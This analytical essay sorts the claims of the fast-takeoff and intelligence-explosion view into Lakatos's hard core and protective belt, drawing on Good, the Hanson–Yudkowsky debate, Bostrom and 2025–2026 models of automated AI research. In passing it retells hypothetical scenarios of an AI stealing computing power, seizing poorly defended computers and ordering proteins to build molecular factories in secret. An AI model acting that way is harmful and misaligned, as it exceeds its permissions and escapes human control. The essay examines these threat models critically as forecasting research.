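# The Hard Core and Protective Belt of the Fast-Takeoff View of AI

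## Lakatos's distinction and the idea of fast takeoff

Fast takeoff is the view that artificial intelligence that reached roughly human ability would then far surpass it before governments, companies and other institutions could respond. People who hold this view disagree about how long that would take, with estimates ranging from hours to a few years. They usually argue that building AI takes intelligence, so an AI that was good at it could help to build a better AI, which would be even better at building AI, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

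Many of the best-known arguments for fast takeoff date from around 2008, well before today's AI systems. They came with assumptions about computer hardware, secrecy between research groups and what happens when AI is near human level, not all of which have held up. The failed assumptions damage the view only to the extent that it depended on them.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) divided a theory into a hard core and a protective belt. The hard core consists of the claims that the theory's holders decline to give up when a prediction fails. The protective belt consists of the auxiliary assumptions that link the core to predictions, which holders revise instead. Advocates of fast takeoff have mostly not described their position in these terms, so any sorting of their claims into core and belt is an analyst's reconstruction, and another analyst might sort them differently.

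### What a failed prediction refutes

Lakatos's favourite example was Newtonian physics, where the hard core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These laws alone do not tell an astronomer what will be in the sky tonight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). The astronomer also needs the positions, masses and velocities of the planets, and some account of how their light reaches the telescope. Only the whole package yields a prediction. So when the prediction fails, the reasoning runs like this:

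1. If the hard core and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the planet will appear at a certain point tonight.
2. The planet does not appear there.
3. Therefore the hard core and the auxiliary assumptions are not all true.

Logicians call this form of inference modus tollens. Write H for the hard core, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The premises are (H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O and ¬O, and the conclusion is ¬(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ). This is equivalent to ¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ, which shows only that the hard core or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, not which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point decades before Lakatos.

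Lakatos added that scientists choose by following a rule, which he called the negative heuristic. They spare the core and look for the fault among the auxiliary assumptions. He illustrated the rule in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) with an invented case in which a planet strays slightly from the path that Newtonian astronomers have calculated for it. The astronomers never suspect Newton's laws. They first propose that an unseen second planet is pulling the first one off course, work out where it must be, and build a bigger telescope to look for it. If they find nothing, they may propose that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet, calculate where the cloud must be, and send up a satellite to detect it. If the satellite detects no cloud, they may decide that the theory behind its instruments was wrong.

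Lakatos meant this as a picture of good science, even if it sounds like a caricature of stubbornness. Each new assumption committed the astronomers to a claim they could check. Sometimes the check confirms the assumption, as in 1846, when Johann Galle found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

The same move can also fail. Newton's laws could explain the drift in Mercury's orbit only if another sizeable body were pulling on the planet, and astronomers never found one. They lived with this anomaly for decades, until Einstein's theory of gravitation explained it. Here the fault did lie in the core. Lakatos still thought astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory until they had a better one. That seems reasonable, since an astronomer in 1860 could not have told from the two anomalies alone that an unseen planet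 caused one and a flaw in Newton's theory caused the other.

Besides a rule against changing the core, scientists need what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints about how to revise the belt, much of it drawn up before any anomaly appears. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, orbiting a fixed sun. His own third law rules this out, since the planet must pull on the sun too, so he had both orbit their common centre of gravity. He went on to several planets, then to planets with size (the mathematics of this step, on Lakatos's account, delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade), then to spinning planets and planets that pull on one another. Observation drove very little of these revisions. While working on the early versions, Newton knew that they were false and roughly what would replace them.

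### Good revisions and bad ones

Anyone can save a theory by changing its auxiliary assumptions, so Lakatos needed a test for such changes. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) applied the test to a series of theories, each made by adjusting the previous one to deal with an anomaly. The series is theoretically progressive if each version predicts some new fact that the previous one did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions also prove true. A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. A fact counts as new only if it was improbable, or even impossible, given what people already knew.

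Edmond Halley's prediction about a comet meets the standard. He used Newton's mechanics to calculate the comet's full path from a short observed stretch and predicted when it would return. At the time, many people took comets for warnings from an angry God. The comet came back after both Newton and Halley had died.

Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, contrasted this success with the record of Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist countries would have neither revolutions nor conflicts of interest with one another. These bold predictions failed. Marxists then explained workers' rising living standards with a theory of imperialism, and also explained why the first socialist revolution happened in backward Russia, why Hungarians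 rose in 1956, and why the Soviet Union and China fell out. Lakatos complained that they cooked up all of these explanations after the event and that none led to a successful prediction of anything surprising. His complaint would stand even if some of the explanations were correct.

Lakatos was hardly a neutral judge. He had been a Stalinist as a young man and had been held in a Hungarian prison camp, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes him as wanting a criterion that would leave Soviet Marxism outside science. A Marxist historian could dispute the details. But the contrast is still useful, because the astronomer who proposes an unseen planet and the Marxist who proposes a theory of imperialism both keep the core and change the belt. The difference is that the astronomer calculates the planet's position, so someone can check for it with a telescope.

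A programme judged "degenerating" can also recover. Lakatos required that a new version predict more than the old one and that some of the new predictions succeed. His best example began in 1815, when William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. But chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving methods of purification, and by 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. The mistake was the unquestioned assumption that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy developed the idea that atoms of different weights can behave identically in chemical reactions, and ordinary chlorine is a mixture of such atoms.

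Lakatos did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, but he insisted that the record of its successes and failures stay public. He set no deadline for abandoning a programme, and he thought a young one might need decades before it got anywhere. His scheme is therefore much more useful for describing how a programme has done so far than for deciding when to give it up.

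A more awkward problem with borrowing the scheme is that scholars can identify a hard core only with hindsight. Allan argued in *Imre Lakatos* (2016) that they also have no clear rules to stop them from picking whatever suits their story. He also discussed an objection by the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who found that some Newtonians had not treated the core as untouchable and had suggested changing the mathematical form of the law of gravitation. In Allan's view, the law survived because changing it would have made gravity harder to understand. Gravity weakens with the square of distance for the same geometrical reason that light does. This suggests a rough but workable test of whether a claim belongs to the core. Asking whether the theory would still explain what it was meant to explain without the claim is better than asking which claims people defend most loudly.

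### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
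3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out this condition. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written a great deal about controlling such machines, ended the quotation just before it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

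The argument also starts with a machine already far cleverer than anyone alive, which is a higher starting point than people tend to remember. Its three steps therefore don't cover how AI gets there from the human level. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He didn't show how he arrived at this figure, and it reads as a guess.

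The word "better" is also too weak to guarantee an explosion. Suppose that each machine designs a successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. The gains add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. Every machine designs a better one, as the second step requires, but there is no explosion. Good needed a claim about how large the improvements are and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky, who is on Good's side, accepted that many people had come to question the "unquestionably". He thought the central issue was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI gains when it uses the output of its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed thinkers. Reinvestment and high returns are the most likely candidates for the hard core of the fast-takeoff view.

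### Explosion, speed-up and takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended fast takeoff in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that planned to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it could emerge and dominate most industries. He asked why an investor should believe in this plan and, if no investor should, why anyone should believe the same story about a small team with an AI. Yudkowsky's answer relied mostly on how strongly and how quickly the output of such a project feeds back into the project.

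Hanson also expected rapid change. He had modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, so that anyone who can buy hardware can get skilled labour, and found that it might double in size within months. Yudkowsky stressed that this general economic speed-up is a different thesis from the intelligence explosion. In Hanson's model, workers become cheap and very numerous, but none is smarter than the smartest human or designs a smarter successor.

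An economic speedup and an intelligence explosion could happen separately. Millions of cheap digital clerks of ordinary ability would speed up the economy without any intelligence explosion. If an AI spent one summer redesigning itself inside a laboratory, that would be an intelligence explosion, but economic statistics might not reflect it until later. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

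An intelligence explosion need not be fast. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

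Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing from analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the illustration separates two questions that people often confuse, whether a process sustains itself and how long each round of feedback takes. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories to improve might be self-sustaining and still give everyone years to react, while an AI that improves by rewriting its own software might not give them that long. Yudkowsky kept the word "explosion" for the violent case, with k well above 1, and called the milder one "combustion". The broader sense of "explosion", any self-sustaining acceleration caused by AI improving AI, is more convenient because it leaves the speed open. Fast takeoff then adds the claim that the acceleration is too fast for institutions to keep up.

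Yudkowsky attached a story to each of his cases, and warned that any such story would "import large numbers of auxiliary assumptions". In the violent story, an AI rewrites its code, buys or steals computing power, becomes smart enough to work out how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the proteins it needs for building molecular factories. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised system from the AI company DeepMind, made the decisive advance in predicting protein structures, and no takeoff was under way. This undermines a detail of the story but has little bearing on the returns to cognitive reinvestment, because AlphaFold was not designing its own successors.

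### Refuted and untriggered premises

Lakatos's astronomers could check their predictions by looking at the sky. Much of the case for fast takeoff is harder to test because it is conditional. Consider the forecast that if the river rises two metres, the cellar will flood. If the river stays low all winter and the cellar stays dry, the forecast has neither succeeded nor failed, and the dry cellar is not evidence either way. A premise of this kind is untriggered until the river rises. It is refuted only if the river rises two metres and the cellar stays dry.

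Good put both kinds of claim into one sentence. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. He was wrong about the date, but his claim that such a machine would set off an explosion was not refuted, because nobody had built one. Good also expected that the machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network and would be good with language. He drew these expectations from his ideas about the brain, so although they look impressive now, they don't count as successful predictions of the explosion claim.

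When a premise predicts what will happen once some condition is met, its defenders can cheat by changing the condition after the prediction fails. If a forecaster says a cellar will flood when the river reaches two metres, and it stays dry at that level, he can claim that the real threshold was always two and a half. Lakatos accused the Marxists of making this sort of repair, which is easy to spot if the threshold was recorded beforehand. Claims about AI seldom specify a threshold, which is one reason critics complain that nobody could ever falsify them. AI becomes "able to improve AI" gradually, as machines take over one part of the research after another, so two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether the test has begun.

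## Sorting the claims into core and auxiliary

People who argue for fast takeoff make some mix of six claims: (1) AI can work on building better AI; (2) the returns on that work are high; (3) more computing power is available than one human-level AI needs, so many copies, or faster ones, could run at once (a hardware overhang); (4) somewhere near human ability, a small further gain produces a very large jump (a human-level threshold); (5) the intelligence explosion happens inside one project, which leaves its rivals far behind (a local takeoff); and (6) research doesn't stall for lack of computing power to run experiments and train new systems (no compute bottleneck).

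No adherent has published a list of which of these the view can do without. The following reconstruction relies on three tests. A claim belongs to the hard core if:

1. every version of the view keeps it;
2. the conclusion falls without it;
3. people who hold the view revise something else when a prediction fails.

None of these tests is enough alone. The first is useful only for claims that somebody disputes, because every version of the view also assumes things its critics accept, such as that computers will keep working. Anyone can check the second by logic alone. The third needs a record of failed predictions, and there are few so far because many of the claims depend on conditions that have not yet occurred.

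### Five versions

The main versions of the fast-takeoff view span eighteen years. In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, only Yudkowsky defended a fast takeoff inside a single AI project. He restated the case at length in a 2013 paper on returns to cognitive reinvestment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), which treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve.

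In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do all of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. An intelligence explosion under those conditions, driven entirely by better algorithms, is called a software intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote about the question for policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan works at the research centre GovAI, and the 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They express returns to research effort as r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

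| Version | The loop | Assumed returns | Auxiliary assumptions | Stated timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 (Yudkowsky's side) | An AI rewrites its own thinking algorithms | No diminishing returns up to human level or for some way past it | Spare hardware, a possible threshold near human ability, one project in front | "Weeks or hours" |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | An AI spends its thinking on better algorithms and more computing power | Large, with k well above 1 | Hardware that the AI already has or can quickly rent; probably one project in front | "Months or years, or days or seconds" |
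| Bostrom, 2014 | An AI takes over most of the work of improving itself | High, if recalcitrance stays low while effort grows | Spare hardware, spare written knowledge to absorb, a leader that may pull away | Minutes to days if fast, months or years if moderate |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI that can do all AI research improves AI software | Software gains outrun the growth in effort behind them | Chips for far more AI researchers than human ones; ways round scarce computing power and slow training | Dramatically better AI "within months" |
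| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI enlarges the research workforce, which builds better AI | r above 1 | Chips for millions of AI researchers; limits on computing power, data and automation that give way | Years of progress in "months or less" |

Every row includes the loop, in which the output of the thinking goes into the next round of thinking. In 2008 the loop was a single program editing its own code. By 2026 it was an AI workforce inside a company, which Chan and colleagues thought could match at least millions of top human researchers once AI reached expert level at today's running costs. Without the loop, humans would still set the pace of AI research, and the argument would give no reason to expect a sudden acceleration beyond that pace.

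High returns also appear in every row, and the loop does little without them. Chan and colleagues explained that if r is below 1, progress fades as good ideas become harder to find. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is above 1, it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Hanson made much the same point against Yudkowsky in 2008, writing that a model can show growth racing to infinity if it leaves out diminishing returns, but that a real "foom" needs a loop much stronger than whatever is damping it. Hanson is a critic of the fast-takeoff view, so his agreement with its later advocates is decent evidence that high returns are part of the core.

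The human-level threshold is easier to place because it fails the first test. Yudkowsky thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" such a threshold, while Forethought explicitly did not assume any sudden jump in capability and relied instead on ordinary software improvements leading to further improvements.

The hardware overhang nearly passes the first test. Forethought and Chan and colleagues expect existing chips to run a huge number of AI researchers as soon as the software is good enough, which is an overhang in all but name, though they don't have an AI seizing badly defended computers, as Yudkowsky did in 2008. The overhang fails the second test because, in the 2026 model, starting with more chips makes the first rounds quicker, but r still determines whether each round is quicker than the last. Yudkowsky likewise listed the overhang in 2008 as one of several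 contributors to a fast takeoff, with self-improvement as the biggest.

The claim that a takeoff would be local is partly a conclusion, though it looks like an assumption. In section 3.9 of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently high returns would produce a single winner almost regardless of anything else. In his deliberately absurd example, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence five seconds later, and the runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in that time. The only exception he allowed was that very large minds might inevitably split into quarrelling parts.

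If he was right, several projects going through takeoff at about the same pace would be evidence against the core. Either large minds do split, or the returns were not so high. But this would count only against the extreme version of high returns. Yudkowsky also described a takeoff in which the returns are high across a whole economy of AIs that trade improvements, and no single AI pulls far ahead. That would still be an intelligence explosion and could still be too fast for human institutions, so a single winner isn't necessary.

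The claim that compute won't be a bottleneck is hard to classify. The 2013 version supposed that an AI could make large gains without waiting for new chip factories, and every row includes a similar assumption. The claim also comes close to passing the second test, since Chan and colleagues accepted that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible if useful experiments need ever more computing power as AI systems grow. However, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separated three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. If compute blocked the software loop, AI could still improve itself by designing and making chips, but factories take years to build. The absence of a compute bottleneck is therefore auxiliary to an intelligence explosion but much closer to the core of a *fast* one, and an analyst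 could reasonably move it into the core.

The 2013 paper also supposed that a superintelligent AI could quickly turn its thinking into enormous power over the physical world. Chan and colleagues did not insist on this, and allowed that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Whether AI can keep making itself smarter is therefore a separate question from what a smarter system can achieve in the world.

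### How little it takes to start

In section 3.10 of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky called Good's ultraintelligent machine a sufficient starting point but far more than necessary, and tried to work out what the minimum starting point might be.

He compared natural selection and human AI research as ways of designing intelligence. Natural selection has no foresight or understanding, yet it produced humans after searching through perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human researchers are vastly cleverer but can try far fewer designs, and after about sixty years they had not set off an intelligence explosion. An AI might fall between the two, cleverer than evolution but less clever than a computer scientist, and able to try many more designs than any computer scientist could. It could also use each improvement straight away in its next search, which evolution can't do.

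Yudkowsky also took the opposite possibility seriously. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. If AI is like that, human researchers will have to do nearly all the work of improving it until it can do computer science about as well as people can.

As an upper limit, he imagined an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel, and exploring computer science more deeply than any human team had. He reasoned that if that machine couldn't build something better than itself, humans couldn't either. His median guess was that an explosion would take much more than an improved optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) but significantly less than the fast von Neumann.

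Any self-sustaining process has a critical point somewhere, just as a reactor does, so the existence of one follows from the loop and belongs to the core. The further claim that the critical point lies close to human ability belongs to the protective belt, and Yudkowsky's own range was far too wide to depend on it.

The same section contains a forecast that is almost impossible to refute. Whenever researchers build a system with a new combination of cleverness and search, they find out whether it is enough to set off an intelligence explosion. By 2013 none had been. Yudkowsky suggested applying Laplace's rule of succession to this record, which gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. He didn't count the failures, but suppose there had been ten. The chance that the next attempt sets off an explosion is then 1 in 12. The chance that at least one of the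 next m attempts does so is m/(n + m + 1), which for ten more attempts is 10/21, or nearly a half. More failures lower the chance for each attempt, but someone using this rule can still expect an explosion after enough attempts.

The upper limit is a better test because it gives a condition under which an explosion should happen if it can happen at all. AI hasn't clearly met that condition yet. Chan and colleagues reported that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. They judged that the resulting productivity gains were still short of what an explosion would need, though probably getting close.

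### From "weeks or hours" to "months or less"

The stated timescale has changed more than anything else in the table. On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Ten days later he wrote that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years.

He reasoned that people should measure time in processor steps rather than on a human scale. A processor that performs two billion steps a second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he regarded that whole range as narrow. This is a good reason not to assume that a takeoff will happen at a human pace, but a weaker reason to expect a quick one, because AI research involves a lot of waiting. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more, however fast the researcher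 thinks.

Hanson replied to this concession that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. The longer timescale therefore left the claim about the loop unchanged but made the view depend more on secrecy, which is an auxiliary assumption.

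The 2013 range of seconds to years was for the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the dispute, put Yudkowsky's estimate at a few hours to a few years, depending on when the measurement starts.

The newer estimates also depend heavily on the starting point. Forethought counted its months from the first AI able to do all AI research. The "months or less" in the 2026 paper is how long AI would take to make advances that would otherwise take years, not the length of a takeoff.

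Chan and colleagues gave enough detail to estimate how long the acceleration might take. They started from full automation, assumed that r stays at its estimated level, and set aside other bottlenecks. Software quality doubles in the first 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings therefore take about 17 months, compared with 40.5 months at today's pace, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. The acceleration would be startling, but a government would have much more time to notice it than in the 2008 story.

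Still, this was not a retreat after a failed prediction, because "weeks or hours" applied only once an AI could do all AI research, and nobody had built one. The method did change. In 2008 Yudkowsky refused to calculate a trajectory because he thought real life would be full of jumps and bottlenecks that no model could capture. The 2026 paper extrapolated from measured rates of software progress. Both versions conclude that people who wait for the explosion before deciding what to do will probably be too late.

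### Who decides what the core is

Yudkowsky came closest to declaring a core, but Hanson, his opponent in the debate, couldn't identify it. Near the end of the debate, Hanson published a post called "What Core Argument?", in which he objected that the visible flaws in human thinking do not show that better designs will be easy to find. He added that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

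In 2013 Yudkowsky set out a "core idea" that the evolution of human ancestors shows no sign of diminishing returns to better brains, and that human minds are so badly designed in so many ways that there must be plenty of room for better ones. He summarized it as "Smart minds build even smarter minds". But he used "core" in the everyday sense of the main reason for a belief, not in Lakatos's sense.

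In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked for the core to be put at risk, which is strange by Lakatos's stricter standard. In Lakatos's account, Newtonians did not do this with the law of gravitation. Yudkowsky wanted each side to turn its position into return curves, which relate effort invested to intelligence gained, and then specify which curves the historical record had ruled out. He believed that history had already falsified most of the regular curves that would not lead to an explosion. He also acknowledged that a formal model might show he was wrong, which would drastically change his plans.

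He is less open-minded in his footnotes. He admitted that if a seemingly trustworthy model showed there would definitely be no intelligence explosion, he probably couldn't help expecting to find a mistake in it, though he would try not to hold it to a higher standard than a model he liked. That expectation is an example of Lakatos's negative heuristic.

In another footnote he imagined learning that engineers had taken some number of years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, and then just as many to reach *Homo sapiens*. This would go against his expectation that the second stretch is short. He wrote that, once over the shock, he would conclude that the engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* by some method that didn't generalise, without building anything really like one. So he had a repair to the protective belt ready before the anomaly appeared. The repair was plausible,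 since chess programs had already beaten humans by methods that were no use for anything else.

The core gets less protection in the newer versions. Chan and colleagues treated r as a number to estimate, and for two of the three research fields they relied on, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. They called for more data. "Hard core" therefore has to mean something weaker here than it did for Lakatos, namely the claims that the view could not survive without and that its holders would give up last. Reinvestment and high returns meet that description. They easily pass the first two tests, but on the third there is more evidence about Yudkowsky's habits than about anyone else's.

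### One programme or several

The first test depends on which versions the analyst counts, and that choice can determine the result in advance. If the analyst leaves out Forethought, for example, a threshold near human ability looks much more central. So it matters whether all five rows belong in the comparison.

The last two clearly do. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the 2026 paper. There are other related models too. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds on Eth and Davidson's work, and both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates of research returns.

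The link to 2008 is much weaker. Chan and colleagues cite Good's 1965 paper but not Yudkowsky or *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky argued from the evolution of brains, whereas the newer authors use economists' models of innovation and records of how quickly software has improved. A Lakatosian would say the two groups have different positive heuristics, because they have different ideas about what to work on next.

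The structure of the argument, though, has hardly changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement would either peter out or explode, and that steady progress would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The 2026 paper has the same three outcomes, with steady progress at the balance point r = 1. (This r is a different quantity from the k in Yudkowsky's reactor example.) The paper also does a fair part of what Yudkowsky proposed in 2013, which was to fit return curves to history, though the idea may not have come from him.

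The fast-takeoff view probably has one core shared by two research traditions. Treating them as a single programme is reasonable when asking what fast takeoff depends on, but less so when assigning credit. For example, better data showing that r is comfortably above 1 would support the claim about returns that both traditions make, but not Yudkowsky's story about molecular factories.

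## How cognition is reinvested in building better AI

The first claim in the hard core is that AI can work on building better AI, so the results of its thinking become an input to further improvement. In December 2008, during the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained why this matters by comparing it to investing in bonds. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest has earned y = mt after t years, where m is the interest paid each year. If she uses the interest to buy more bonds, her holdings grow in proportion to their size, so dy/dt = my and y grows as e^(mt). At 7 per cent, her money doubles in about 14 years if she sets the interest aside and in about 10 if she reinvests it.

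In human research, knowledge and tools improve but the researchers' brains stay the same. An AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would also improve the researcher. This is why Yudkowsky expected self-improvement that feeds back on itself to either die out or accelerate explosively. He thought it would be odd for computer chips to keep improving at their old exponential rate once the researchers were running on those chips.

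One reader objected that this was a false choice. In dy/dt = my, m can take any value, so no line separates slow growth from fast. The reader was right about that equation. If m is 0.07 a year, y doubles every ten years. If m is 7, it doubles every five weeks, and every speed in between is possible. But this equation describes steady exponential growth, the very case that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. A more general loop is

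dy/dt = m·y^p

where the proportional growth rate is m·y^(p−1). This rate falls as y grows if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1. The sharp line is at p = 1, whatever the value of m.

An AI can put every gain in intelligence back into improving itself and still speed up very little. A computer scientist writing on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, considered a machine whose speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After time T, its intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

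The objection still has some force. When p is 2 and y starts at 1, y reaches infinity after 1/m years, which is one year if m is 1 and a century if m is 0.01. So an intelligence explosion needs p above 1, but a fast takeoff also needs a large enough m, which Yudkowsky's argument about the shape of the curve does not establish.

Recent models usually take y to be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed how this closes the loop. Economists often write the growth of knowledge as dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β). Here A is efficiency, L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 because good ideas get harder to find. If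 AI does the research, then L is the number of chips, C, times A. Substituting C·A for L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

so the exponent p is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, which is the same balance point as r = 1 in Chan and colleagues' paper. Ord pointed out that this is strictly a labour explosion, since the AI workers become more numerous without becoming any cleverer. He regarded it as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on its own intelligence.

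### The time for one trip round the loop

These equations assume that every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test the next system before it can help. Suppose that dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years. A then reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that the gains arrive once a year and each round adds A². A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it is above three million after five years. A still grows very fast, but it never becomes infinite, because any given period contains a limited number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

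Ord called the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proved that growth towards a vertical asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to keep growing without limit as the rounds go on. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total eventually passes any number, but the total is finite if each round takes half as long as the one before.

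Ord took an example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who modelled the process in 1985. In his example, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. The table compares this with two slower cases, one in which every doubling takes two years and one in which no doubling can take less than three months.

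| Doublings completed | Computer speed | Years needed if every round takes 2 years | Years needed if each round takes half as long as the last | Years needed if rounds halve but never fall below 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16× | 8 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 20 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 40 | just under 4 | 7.75 |

With the three-month minimum, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into exponential growth at eight times the original rate. Ord thought some minimum was very likely. Redesigning the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools might take seconds, but designing a better pretraining process (the first and largest stage of training) takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology takes decades. He expected the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon unless the slower parts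 improved too.

This is a problem for the smooth projection in Chan and colleagues' paper, where the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks. If training a new model still takes three months, a single round has to deliver at least six doublings, or most of the gains have to come from changes that need no new training run. Either might happen, but the shrinking doubling times don't show that either will.

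Fast takeoff doesn't need a vertical asymptote, so the asymptote belongs in the protective belt. Ord warned that even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year. He also showed that measuring a short stretch of the curve can't confirm or rule out growth towards an asymptote. If an AI's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but still have no asymptote. He suggested that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

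### From a single program to a laboratory

The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 account edited its own source code, but he did not think this alone would be enough for the real intelligence explosion. He expected that explosion to come once the AI could do AI theory, which he described as being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

Another reader of the same post doubted that editing the code would achieve much. He expected a working AI's code to be short and already well optimised, and most of its mind to consist of numbers learned from experience, which even the AI would struggle to reorganise. He wrote that it might still build a better successor, but that the "self" part might not work. This was a good guess, since today's leading models consist mostly of numbers set during training, and companies improve them largely by training them further or training new ones. Someone else replied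 that there is nothing magic about "self", because an AI that can write a better AI can do so whatever anyone calls the result. That also seems right for the purposes of the loop.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, revived an old question by asking the AI companies what the "self" in self-improvement is. In the newer accounts of fast takeoff, the best answer is a laboratory. The central example in *Three types of intelligence explosion* is an AI company whose research and engineering are fully automated.

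The inputs to such a laboratory are chips, data, experiments and labour, which includes deciding what to try, writing the code and judging the results. Data matters more than the 2008 debate suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) described a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially.

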